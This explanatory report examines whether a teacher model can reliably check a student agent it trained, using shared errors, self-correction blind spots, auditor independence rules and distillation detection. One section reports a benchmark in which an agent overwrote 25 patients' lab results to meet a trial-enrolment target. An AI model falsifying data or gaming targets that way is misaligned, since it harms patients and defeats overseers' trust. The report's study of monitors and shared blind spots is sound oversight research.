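| Right answer | 82% | 29% |
| The student's wrong answer | 1% | 35% |
| Other failures | 17% | 36% |

The teacher could usually solve these problems, but it reached the student's wrong answer more often as it read more of the flawed solution. When the student's solution was correct, the teacher's accuracy stayed at 93% or more wherever the solution was cut off, so length alone doesn't explain the decline in accuracy on flawed ones.

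The researchers then asked the teacher to list the errors in the same unfinished solutions, which were divided into numbered paragraphs. The teacher didn't have the correct answer, but another model, Qwen3-8B, did, and it judged whether each listed error was real. Qwen3-8B judged 73% of the listed errors to be real where the teacher's continuations succeeded less than a fifth of the time, and 74% where they succeeded at least four-fifths of the time. The teacher's criticisms were therefore about as valid on solutions it rarely continued correctly as on those it usually did. The study found the same pattern with a smaller student.

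These percentages measure precision, the share of the teacher's flags that are right, but not recall, the share of errors that the teacher finds. Suppose a solution contains ten errors. A teacher that flags four, of which three are real, has a precision of 75% and finds 30% of the errors. A teacher that flags twelve, of which nine are real, has the same precision but finds 90%. Both teachers would get the same percentage in this study, and the firm would need recall to get its value of d.

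The critique test also used only the 85 problems that the teacher could usually solve, so most of the errors were the student's own slips, like mixing up Harmon and Harman. The test left out the other 65 problems, which are more like the invoice rule because the teacher got them right only 14% of the time, even from scratch. The judge was also a Qwen3 model, so it might have accepted some criticisms that a person or an unrelated model would have rejected.

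A correct criticism can fail to stop an error if the checker reverses it in its explanation. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example from a counting problem whose answer is 48. The student answered 54, and a checker without special training marked the answer incorrect. But in its explanation, the checker recalculated the total as 54 and concluded that the student was right. At the accounting firm, an advisor like this would both reject and endorse the same deletion.

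The critique study then used the teacher's criticisms in training. The student rewrote each wrong solution from the last error the teacher named, and the teacher graded the rewrite with its criticism in view. The student averaged 54.7% on six sets of maths problems, compared with 50.1% after ordinary on-policy distillation. But the teacher had the correct answers when it wrote its criticisms for this training. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) deals with the same weakness by using the teacher's guidance only where the teacher can continue from the student's text to the right answer. This also requires an answer key, which an advisor deciding whether to delete a file doesn't have.

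### Missing in one's own text what one catches in a user's

The teacher may have followed errors it could identify partly because of how the researchers presented the text. The student's words appeared as the beginning of the teacher's own answer when it continued a solution, but as a student's work when it wrote a critique. In other experiments, models corrected an error far more often when it appeared to be someone else's.

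*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested this by showing models the same error either in their own output or in a user's message. A follow-up, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models, where 0% would mean that a model corrected its own text as readily as a user's. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

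Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The models could evidently already correct many of these errors and needed only a prompt to reconsider. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that their training had included few examples of writers correcting their own mistakes. The blind spot resembles Khullar and colleagues' finding that models judge their own actions leniently.

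If the advisor sees the agent's proposal as someone else's work, it should avoid most of this blind spot, which is good news for the firm. But it still won't recognise the invoice rule as a mistake, because the experiments cover only errors that a model can correct when a user makes them. If the advisor believes that the six years start at the last invoice, it will accept the date whoever wrote it, and "Wait" only gives it a chance to repeat the same calculation.

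### Errors a model makes every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors a model repeats from those it makes only sometimes. They asked models questions about science and general knowledge, then sampled 15 more answers to each question. If the model's main answer was wrong and all 15 samples agreed with it, they called the error self-consistent. A self-consistent error is the nearest match to one a teacher would make again, although each model was checking its own answers, not a student's.

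In one test, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "True" as a score. They used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across four models and two sets of questions, AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.85 for errors that varied between samples, but between 0.53 and 0.75 for self-consistent errors. It was lower for self-consistent errors in all eight comparisons.

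Estimating the share of errors caught from an AUROC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. On the science questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.63 for self-consistent errors and 0.76 for the others. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 10% of right answers would flag about 20% of the model's self-consistent errors and 39% of the others. If the firm's teacher performed like this on inherited errors, it would catch 60 of the 300 and leave about 242 errors uncaught, while flagging about 950 correct actions.

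Methods that look for variation between a model's answers did worse. One performed at about chance or below on self-consistent errors, because the answers it compared were all the same. The firm also cannot count on larger models to remove the problem. In the Qwen and Llama models that Tan and colleagues tested, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

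An unrelated model often doesn't share a model's self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. A teacher and its student would share far more, since inherited errors are shared by definition.

Tan and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect errors from a model's internal activations. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a classifier that read the model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Classifiers that read a larger model's activations as it processed the same answers did better, scoring 0.874 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.869 with Qwen2.5-72B, which is from the same family as the smaller model. In this test, a checker's size seemed to matter at least as much as its family, though neither larger model was chosen for having trained the smaller one.

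### Checking one's own work, a relative's and a stranger's

For a broader comparison, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models check answers from themselves, from other models in their family and from models in other families. The study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. It measured verifier gain:

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

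Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. So improving a model may make it better at checking other families' answers without making it any better at checking its own.

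Lu and colleagues then measured how similar the models' written solutions were. Within and across model families, a checker was more likely to accept a wrong answer from a model whose solutions resembled its own. An advisor may therefore miss more errors from an agent that learned to write like it. The study did not single out pairs in which one model had trained the other, so it can't show how much distillation adds to the similarity already present within a model family.

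The gains partly depend on how much checking a model has already done. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They suggest that a model which checks its work as it goes has already removed many of the errors it can find, so a separate check by the same model is left mostly with errors it can't find. An agent that has learned this habit from its teacher might likewise remove the errors the teacher would have caught, leaving the teacher little to do as an advisor.

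Accurate models may also accept more of their own wrong answers because their errors are subtler. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that errors by stronger models were harder for checkers to identify, while problem difficulty did not predict what share of errors they caught. This supports the explanation that Rajput and colleagues gave when their judge missed more errors from larger students. It also means that comparing self-checking with checking across families can be unfair, because a strong model that checks itself always judges a strong model's errors, while its average over other families includes errors by weaker models. To isolate the effect of family, a checker from the same family and a checker from another would have to judge the same errors.

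### When checking is easier than answering

A teacher may be good at checking one kind of task and poor at another. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, checking helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less with questions about science, social science and common sense, because checking those answers takes much the same knowledge as producing them. It also helped less with matrix multiplication, because the most obvious way to check the product of two tables of numbers is to calculate it again.

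Song and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between factual questions and small Sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model was right on 41% of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, and checking its own answers changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. It solved only 9% of the Sudoku puzzles, but checking raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from checking on Sudoku, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

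These factual results look worse than those of Tan and colleagues, whose models had some ability to detect even errors they made every time, but the two studies measured different things. Song and colleagues measured whether the checker could choose a better answer to the same question. Tan and colleagues measured whether it was less confident in its wrong answers to some questions than in its right answers to others. A model can have low confidence in a wrong answer without being able to identify the right one. That is enough for an advisor whose job is to pass doubtful deletions to a person, since it doesn't have to identify the correct date.

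Even in mathematics, simple checks catch only some kinds of error. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined wrong solutions to maths word problems and found a false equation in only 32.9% of them. In the rest, every equation was true. The most common failures were a wrong plan carried out correctly and a misread question answered correctly. In one solution, the model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem didn't call for, but made no other mistakes. The study's detector flagged 12% of the solutions with wrong plans, but 18.3% of correct solutions.

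The invoice rule is an error of this kind. If the last invoice is dated March 2020, the agent adds six years and gets March 2026. The addition is correct, so checking it won't reveal that the agent started from the wrong event.

The evidence from mathematical proofs seems more hopeful. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly checks and revises its proofs for olympiad problems. In its developers' experience, the checker seldom misses a critical error, and running it a few more times would very likely catch any it missed, but they give no measured rate. A written proof also sets out every step for a checker to test, whereas an agent's proposal to delete a folder may leave out the assumption that makes it wrong.

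Code can be run, so a failed test can provide evidence of an error even if the model doesn't recognise it in the text. The critique study suggests that tests could replace its answer key in coding tasks. The tests still have to cover the mistake, though, and the teacher's own tests may not.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) also proposes a way to train agents that work through a computer's command line to check their own work more carefully. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from examples in which the teacher checks its own attempts. In the proposed method, the student makes the attempt and a stronger teacher takes over to check and repair it, so the student sees corrections of the mistakes it really makes. But if the teacher approves a deletion that was based on the invoice date, the student learns to approve it too.

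A checker can verify a fact much more easily if it can see that fact, such as the text of the retention rule. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied what judges saw on seven sets of tasks, using three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. What a judge saw mattered more than which judge it was. About a tenth of the source material provided almost all the benefit, so the firm might need to supply only the paragraph about retention and the date when work for the client ended.

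Leaving out that information can introduce errors as well as let them through. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the requirements, it got worse at following instructions and answering questions. An advisor that has seen neither the rule nor the client's correspondence could similarly persuade a correct agent to make a wrong deletion.

More copies of the same teacher would not supply the missing information. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves, in a simple model of critics checking claims, that critics who share a blind spot cannot reduce errors below the level the blind spot sets. Reducing errors further requires something new, such as a tool, another source of evidence or human expertise. This agrees with Han's result for chains of checks.

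### Judging harm after causing it

Recognising harm can be different from recalling a fact, because a model may do something it would condemn if asked. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models tasks in which meeting a target honestly was difficult or impossible. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Without evidence, Minimax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as probable data entry errors and overwrote all 25 records with values that passed.

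Models broke the rules in this way in anywhere from 0% of runs (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20). The researchers then asked the models to judge their own runs, which they had carried out under pressure to meet the target. The models often called these runs unethical.

These models judged their own violations to be wrong, which is close to what the firm needs from its teacher. The result suggests that a teacher could usefully check an agent that has learned to break rules under pressure. If the office agent deletes files that are still in use because a manager wants the disk cleared by Friday, its teacher might do the same in its place. But as an advisor, the teacher doesn't have to clear the disk, so it may readily recognize that the deletion is wrong.

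But "often" doesn't give the firm a value for d. A panel of other models decided which runs counted as violations, so any harm that current models generally overlook would not have counted. The firm would also need to know how often a model calls acceptable runs unethical. And the models were told the rules at the start of each task, so most of the violations probably came from ignoring a rule, not from misunderstanding it. With the invoice rule, by contrast, the teacher is trying to follow the law but has it wrong.

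### What an average of 30% can hide

The firm's teacher may therefore flag most inherited errors of one kind and none of another. Suppose that 100 of the 300 inherited errors come from a habit of deleting files that are still in use when the disk is nearly full, and 200 come from the invoice rule. The teacher flags 90 of the first group and none of the second:

| Source of the inherited errors | Errors | Flagged | Uncaught |
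|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files in use to free up space | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Counting from the last invoice | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 300 | 90 | 210 |

The average is still 30%, and 212 errors go uncaught, including the two missed slips. But the average would be a poor guide for an office where late advisory work is more common, because the teacher would miss every additional error.

The split also suggests that the developer should fix the invoice rule first. Correcting that rule in the agent would reduce uncaught errors from 212 to 12. Training the agent out of its disk-space habit would reduce them only to 202, because the advisor was already catching most of those mistakes. But if the developer corrected only the agent, the advisor would still count from the last invoice and could object each time the agent rightly kept one of those 200 files.

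## What do auditor independence rules say about reviewing one's own work?

A teacher that approves its student's actions is reviewing its own work, which accounting rules often forbid auditors to do. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair, and investors rely on that opinion because the auditor did not prepare the accounts. That reason no longer holds if the auditor's firm supplied some of the figures. Regulators ban such self-review in some cases and accept lesser precautions in others. Some of those precautions would also work for an AI advisor, while others depend on the reviewers being people.

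### Five threats to an auditor's judgement

Many countries base their rules on a code from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), the rulebook of a large professional body, reproduces the code's 2025 edition. It lists five threats:

- **Self-interest:** a financial or other interest influences the accountant's judgement.
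- **Self-review:** the accountant relies on an earlier judgement or piece of work, by themselves or a colleague, without evaluating it properly.
- **Advocacy:** the accountant promotes a client's position so far that they lose their objectivity.
- **Familiarity:** a long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work.
- **Intimidation:** real or perceived pressure stops the accountant from acting objectively.

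Because self-review includes the work of colleagues, a firm can't remove the threat just by giving the audit to someone else in the same office. The definition doesn't mention dishonesty. An accountant can re-examine an old judgement in good faith and find it convincing for the same reasons as before. The code also covers unconscious bias. One of its examples is anchoring, where a person starts from an initial figure and gives too little weight to later information.

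The code requires independence of mind, which means nothing compromises the auditor's judgement. It also requires independence in appearance, which means avoiding circumstances that would make a reasonable, informed outsider doubt that judgement. Nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind, so many of the detailed rules restrict things outsiders can see, such as investments in the client or other work for it.

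If a threat is too serious, the accountant must remove its cause, reduce it with a safeguard, or refuse the work. Refusal is the only option for some threats under the code.

### The firm that valued the warehouse

Suppose a company owns a warehouse that earns $1 million a year in rent, and asks an accounting firm to value it. The firm assumes the rent will continue indefinitely and divides it by 5%, its estimate of the yearly return buyers expect, which gives $20 million. But buyers of similar warehouses expect 6.25%, so the building is worth $16 million.

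The same firm then audits the company's accounts. The $20 million matches the valuation report, the rent matches the leases, and the division is correct. The only mistake is the 5%, which came from the firm's own valuers. The office agent makes the same kind of mistake when it correctly adds six years to the wrong date.

Under the international code, the firm must consider whether the valuation could affect the accounts it will audit, and whether its audit team could end up evaluating or relying on the judgements behind that valuation, before it accepts the work. Here both are possible, so the firm can't do the valuation if the client is a public-interest entity, such as a listed company, bank or insurer.

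This general ban dates from IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021). It covers any service that might create a self-review threat, whether or not the auditor would be biased. ICAEW's *Provision of non-assurance services*, guidance from a professional body in England and Wales, adds that a firm can't justify a banned service by arguing that the amount is too small to matter.

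IRBA's *Prohibition List for PIE Audit Clients*, a summary from South Africa's audit regulator, says the ban also applies when a firm sells or licenses technology that performs the service. So an auditor couldn't license valuation software to the company and treat the $20 million as somebody else's work.

For other clients, the code bans the firm from doing a valuation that is both highly subjective and large enough to matter to the accounts. Otherwise the firm may be able to use safeguards, such as having people outside the audit team do the valuation.

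The US rules lead to the same result for the warehouse if the company is publicly traded. Under Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (*Qualifications of accountants*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), an auditor may lack independence if it and the client have shared or conflicting interests, or if it audits its own work, acts as the client's manager or employee, or acts as the client's advocate. The rule also bans an auditor from providing valuation services to the client unless it can reasonably conclude that the audit won't cover the results.

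After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Section 201, now part of the US Code (2019), bars an auditor from providing valuations, bookkeeping, or financial information system design to a public company while auditing it. The auditor can still sell these services to companies it doesn't audit.

### What each precaution can fix

| Precaution | Example | Main fault it addresses |
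|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | The auditor cannot value the warehouse | The audit relies on the firm's own judgement |
| Separate teams | Different people value the warehouse and audit it | People defend their own work |
| Rotation | A new partner takes over the audit | A long relationship makes the auditor too accepting |
| Cooling-off period | The firm waits before auditing a company run by a recent colleague | Personal ties affect the audit |

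Auditors can criticise the valuation more easily if a separate team prepared it, because they don't have to admit a mistake of their own. But if both teams use a company manual that recommends 5%, the auditors may still accept the figure. They may also be reluctant to embarrass their colleagues.

Section 203 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to rotate off after five consecutive years. A new lead partner may question things that the old one had stopped noticing, but still works for the firm that produced the valuation. Congress ordered a study of requiring companies to change audit firms, but didn't make it a requirement.

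Section 206 sets a cooling-off period of one year. For example, a firm can't audit a company whose chief financial officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit began. This reduces the chance that the auditors will go easy on a former colleague, but it doesn't stop the firm from auditing its own valuation of the warehouse if the valuer never left the firm.

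Of these measures, only prohibition requires the company to get its valuation from a different firm. That firm might also choose 5%, but the auditor would then be examining another firm's choice.

### Do other services make audits worse?

In 2001, the SEC began requiring most public companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for services other than auditing. Researchers could then test whether companies that bought more of these services had less reliable accounts, and the results are mixed.

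In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) examined about 3,000 companies. They estimated how much of each company's reported profit came from unusual accounting adjustments that managers could influence. Companies that paid their auditors relatively more for nonaudit services tended to have larger adjustments and were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts.

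*Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) analysed a similar number of companies. After accounting for each company's performance, it found no reliable link between these fees and adjustments that raised profits. It also found no reliable link between the fees and meeting forecasts. The earlier result therefore depended partly on how researchers estimated a normal adjustment.

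Both studies are better suited to detecting self-interest than self-review. A large fee gives an auditor a reason to please the client, but it is weak evidence of whether the audit relied on the firm's own earlier judgement.

In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that had corrected their published accounts for the years 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that had not. Fees for designing financial information systems and for internal audit work, two services that Sarbanes-Oxley later banned, had no significant positive link with corrections, but fees for unspecified services had some positive link. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax services corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful about the company from the tax work.

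This is some evidence against the view that self-review usually spoils an audit. But a company corrects its accounts only after somebody finds an error. If the valuer and the auditor both accept the 5%, the error may never be found, and the company will count as having reliable accounts. The statistics on OpenAI's code reviewer have the same weakness.

### Where a teacher resembles the valuer

The two questions in the international code work well for a teacher. Its judgements affect the agent's actions through training, and as an advisor it then evaluates actions based on those judgements. The wrong date in the invoice rule has the same role as the 5%, because each is an earlier judgement by the reviewer that is already part of what it reviews.

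When the agent makes a slip of its own, such as the Harmon and Harman mix-up, the teacher isn't reviewing its own mistake. The accountants' ban would still rule out the whole arrangement, because it covers any service that might create a self-review threat. In the example with 10,000 actions, a developer who followed the ban would give up an advisor that caught 198 of the agent's 200 slips of its own. The ban would be worthwhile only if the replacement advisor caught more errors overall.

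Independence rules can also miss a shared error. They cover relationships that can make errors more likely to go unnoticed, but don't involve comparing the errors themselves. Two audit firms with no ties to each other may both choose 5% because their staff learned from the same textbook. One firm could then value the warehouse and the other could audit it without breaking any of these rules. Similarly, two unrelated models may both have learned the invoice rule from the same mistaken web pages.

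### Where the comparison weakens

An auditor who finds a mistake in a valuation their own firm prepared has reasons to keep quiet, since admitting it could lose the client's fees, damage the firm's reputation or lead to a lawsuit. A teacher has no fees or reputation of its own to protect, but it may still approve the wrong deletion because the weights that produced the mistake in training also produce its verdict.

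Models can still be lenient towards work that resembles their own. But a teacher with the wrong invoice rule needs better information or a different reviewer, rather than the better incentive needed by an auditor who knows the right return and stays silent.

Auditors also have an incentive to recheck doubtful figures, because an auditor who approves misleading accounts may face a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. The threat of a fine doesn't give a teacher any new information about the retention date, but it may persuade the company that supplies the teacher to test it more thoroughly.

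Auditors also keep learning between jobs. The valuer might read about recent warehouse sales and realise that 5% was too low. A teacher's weights stay the same until a developer changes them, so its answer will usually change only if it gets different evidence or instructions.

Models are easier to regulate than human auditors in one respect, because a developer can test a model repeatedly without it remembering earlier attempts. The developer can run an advisor on thousands of cases with known answers and measure its miss rate, so there is less need to guess from its relationship with the agent whether it will be a good check. However, the test can reveal the invoice rule only if the person who wrote the answers knew the correct date.

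### Which precautions work for a teacher?

A ban on reviewing one's own work also suits AI advisors if the replacement had no part in the agent's training and makes different errors. Suppose the accounting firm replaces the teacher with an unrelated advisor that is wrong on 10% of actions, compared with the teacher's 4%. If its errors are independent of the agent's, it misses 50 of the agent's 500 errors, while the teacher misses 302. It also raises 950 false alarms, compared with the teacher's 98. The less accurate model is therefore the safer advisor here, provided people have time to deal with the false alarms. Models' errors are seldom fully independent, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

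Separate teams offer much less protection if they are copies of one model. Suppose one copy trains the agent and another approves its actions. If both count from the last invoice, the second copy will approve the 300 inherited errors, even if the two have different names and instructions. The international code treats everyone in an accounting firm as a possible source of self-review, and that reasoning applies even more strongly to copies with identical weights.

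Rotating advisors helps only if the new advisor makes different errors from the old one. Starting a new conversation clears the old discussion but leaves the weights unchanged. Moving to a newer version of the teacher may not help much if the developer trained it on the old version's answers. Rotating to an unrelated model could help more. If the teacher reviewed half of the 10,000 actions and the original unrelated advisor, with its 4% error rate, reviewed the other half, about 161 errors would go uncaught on average, compared with 302 if the teacher reviewed them all and 20 if the unrelated advisor did.

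A cooling-off period can weaken an auditor's loyalty to former colleagues. It has almost no equivalent for AI models, because leaving a model unused for a year doesn't change what it learned.

Another remedy in the code may be more useful. If a firm has valued an asset and the owner later wants to appoint it as auditor, one way to address the threat is to have a different firm evaluate or redo the valuation. For the office agent, a person or an unrelated model could work out the retention date from the client's correspondence without seeing the agent's answer, so that a wrong date wouldn't anchor the reviewer. This would take more work than asking the teacher to approve the agent's calculation, so the firm using the agent might reserve it for actions it can't undo.

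### Independence in the AI audit laws of 2026

New American laws apply independence rules to people and companies that audit AI developers. These laws show whether lawmakers have recognised self-review as a problem in AI, and whether their rules cover the models that auditors use. They don't regulate an advisor that approves an office agent's actions.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire a third party every year to check whether it has followed the act's rules on managing catastrophic risks.

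The Illinois law's rules on auditor independence deal mainly with money. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor must also report any conflicts of interest and how it manages them. The audit provisions don't explicitly ban auditors from reviewing their own earlier work, as when a consultant helps write a developer's safety procedures and later audits whether they meet the law. The law does require audits to be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, and those standards might rule this out.

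California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars registered auditors from evaluating their own work, including any system, process, control or assessment that they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company. The law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits.

AB 1405 also has a cooling-off rule, which bars an auditor from assigning someone to an audit if that person worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had a significant part in what the audit covers. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them only while they are taking part in the audit. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's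 standards.

Neither SB 315's audit provisions nor AB 1405 has a specific independence rule for AI tools. Under AB 1405, an auditor is a person, partnership or corporation, so a model that helps with the audit isn't an auditor. If an auditor uses a developer's own model to read the evidence about that developer's safety controls, the ban on reviewing one's own work doesn't clearly apply, because the auditor didn't build the model. A broader ban on relationships that could impair the auditor's objectivity might apply, but the law doesn't specify whether using the developer's model counts as such a relationship.

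The international code warns accountants about automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output even when other information casts doubt on it. That warning would apply to an auditor who accepted the model's summary too readily, but it wouldn't help the auditor find out whether the model and the controls had the same flaw.

Another California law, SB 813, comes closer to covering the tools assessors use. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it lets the state designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, although developers don't have to use them. The state must consider whether an organisation depends on the developer for its operations or management. Applicants must list the technologies they plan to use, and designated organisations must report changes every year. These requirements could alert the state to an assessor that relies on the developer's own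 model. But the law doesn't explicitly require anyone to disclose which other models trained that tool, so an assessor could use another company's model without learning that the model under review had helped train it.

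## How can a developer measure and increase the independence that remains?

To test for mistakes that the agent and the advisor share, a developer has to record where each came from, count how many of the agent's errors the advisor misses, and compare that with how many of the same errors an unrelated advisor misses. The results show which remedies are worth paying for.

### Recording the lineage

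OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists three things one model can learn from another: its answers, its reasoning, and its judgements about which answers are better. A lineage record should cover all three for both the agent and the advisor. It should also name each one's base model, any model that wrote or filtered its training data, and the version of each. Data of unknown authorship, such as purchased chat logs, needs its own entry.

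The record can go out of date after deployment. Suppose an advisor had no part in training the agent, but its comments appear in the agent's working sessions. If the developer trains the next agent on those sessions, the advisor will have helped train that agent.

A firm that buys its agent may have no record to consult, but researchers have developed tests for distillation. Training on a teacher's text makes that text easier for the student to predict. Some text is easy for any model to predict, though, so Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspected student with an earlier version of itself. For text written by a possible teacher, they calculate

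score = (earlier version's loss) − (suspected student's loss)

The loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens in the text. Suppose the loss on one teacher's text falls from 0.80 to 0.62 between versions, and the loss on another's falls from 0.75 to 0.70. The scores are the drops in loss, 0.18 and 0.05, so the first teacher is the more likely source.

Rawat and colleagues distilled 19 students themselves, and for each one the method picked the right teacher out of four candidates. Without the earlier version for comparison, the same calculation never identified two of the three teachers they had used. In the main test, the method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models that had learned from it.

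Those tests assumed that one of the candidates was the teacher. It is harder to tell whether any of them was, because a cut-off score that suits one teacher may not suit another. When Rawat and colleagues set the cut-off without using any students of the teacher being tested, the results were correct in 46 of 76 cases. When the real teacher was missing from the list, the method wrongly picked out another model in 5 of 19 cases. The method also assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training, but many current models have a more complicated history.

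The method failed on all seven DeepSeek students when the researchers used only the teacher's final answers, without its reasoning. Companies such as OpenAI hide their models' reasoning partly to prevent distillation, but this also makes distillation harder for outsiders to detect. The teacher's developer still has the reasoning, so it could use the method.

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) train two groups of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and one on reference answers, and use them to judge how unusual the suspect model's score is. Their test detected every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but they tried only one teacher and one type of student.

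A developer can also watermark the teacher's text in advance by adding a faint statistical pattern that students pick up. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the method in *Watermark Basins* (2026) detected 96% to 100% of students for each of four teachers. With the rate set at 0.1% and a wider range of students, it detected 45% in one setting, compared with 1.3% for a baseline method.

Tests that compare weights can miss distillation. The score in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) separates altered copies of a model from models unrelated to it or only distilled from it, so a negative result doesn't prove that a firm's advisor didn't teach its agent. The paper recommends combining its scores with release records and human review. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspected model, but assumes that nobody has adapted the model to evade the test.

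### Labelling actions without either model

The developer next collects a random sample of actions that the agent proposed, say 4,000, and finds out which were right. The answers must not come from the agent or the advisor. In the example with 10,000 actions, suppose the accounting firm used the teacher's decisions as the answer key. The teacher objects whenever it would have decided differently, so it would object to every action the key marked wrong and to none that the key marked right. Its measured miss rate would be zero, although its true miss rate is 60%.

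Instead, someone at the firm could work out each retention date from the client's file and the text of the rule before seeing the agent's proposal. Even rare labelling mistakes can distort the result. If the agent is wrong on 200 of the 4,000 actions and people mislabel 1% of all actions, about 38 correct actions will be labelled as errors. The advisor will approve nearly all of them, and each approval will be counted as a miss, which raises the measured miss rate from 60% to about 66%. Having a second person recheck the roughly 236 actions labelled as errors would remove most of the distortion.

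### Counting misses and false alarms

The advisor should see each action as it would in deployment, with the same instructions and evidence and at the same point in the conversation. A developer can save money by asking for the advisor's verdict within the agent's own conversation, which reuses the earlier computation. But Khullar and colleagues warn that this format can look reliable in tests on another model's actions, then work worse on the actions it will really review. A developer who relies on those tests may choose the wrong threshold for approval.

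The developer should test the agent's sampled outputs as well as its most likely ones, because Li and colleagues found that testing only the most likely outputs can hide an inherited error.

At a 5% error rate, 4,000 labelled actions contain about 200 errors. If the advisor misses a share m of n errors, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

For a measured miss rate of 60%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 53% and 67%. Halving the margin would take 16,000 actions. If the agent erred on only 1% of actions, the original 4,000 would contain 40 errors and the margin would be about 15 points.

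The same sample estimates the false alarm rate much more precisely, because it contains 3,800 correct actions. If the advisor flags 1% of them, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the work is labelling, which would take over 300 hours for 4,000 actions at five minutes each.

The developer can then have the advisor attempt each task the agent got wrong, several times and in fresh conversations, to see which errors it would also make. Suppose the advisor repeats 120 of the agent's 200 errors but flags 36 of those 120 when it reviews the agent's work. It detects 30% of the errors it would make itself, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

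### Separating lineage from difficulty

A high miss rate doesn't prove that the training caused the misses, because the agent's errors may be hard for any model to spot. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of one model had to interpret their teammates' behaviour. Differences in difficulty alone predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as would be expected if the copies erred independently. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 made 1.66 times as many joint errors as difficulty predicted, while two smaller models showed no such excess. Using different models would remove only this excess.

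To measure the effect of lineage, the developer needs an unrelated advisor of similar accuracy and a second agent trained by that advisor. Ideally, both agents start from the same base model and learn from the same prompts. The developer also adjusts the advisors to flag the same share of correct actions, because otherwise the stricter one would seem better at catching errors.

Suppose teachers A and B each review the errors of both students, with these invented miss rates:

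| Advisor | Errors by A's student | Errors by B's student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 60% | 35% |
| Teacher B | 35% | 50% |

On the errors of A's student, teacher A's miss rate is 25 points higher than B's. Part of the reason could be that A is worse at spotting errors in general. On the errors of B's student, however, A's miss rate is 15 points lower than B's. If lineage adds the same amount, k, to each teacher's miss rate on its own student, then the general difference between the teachers cancels out:

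k = ½ × [(60 − 35) + (50 − 35)] = 20 points

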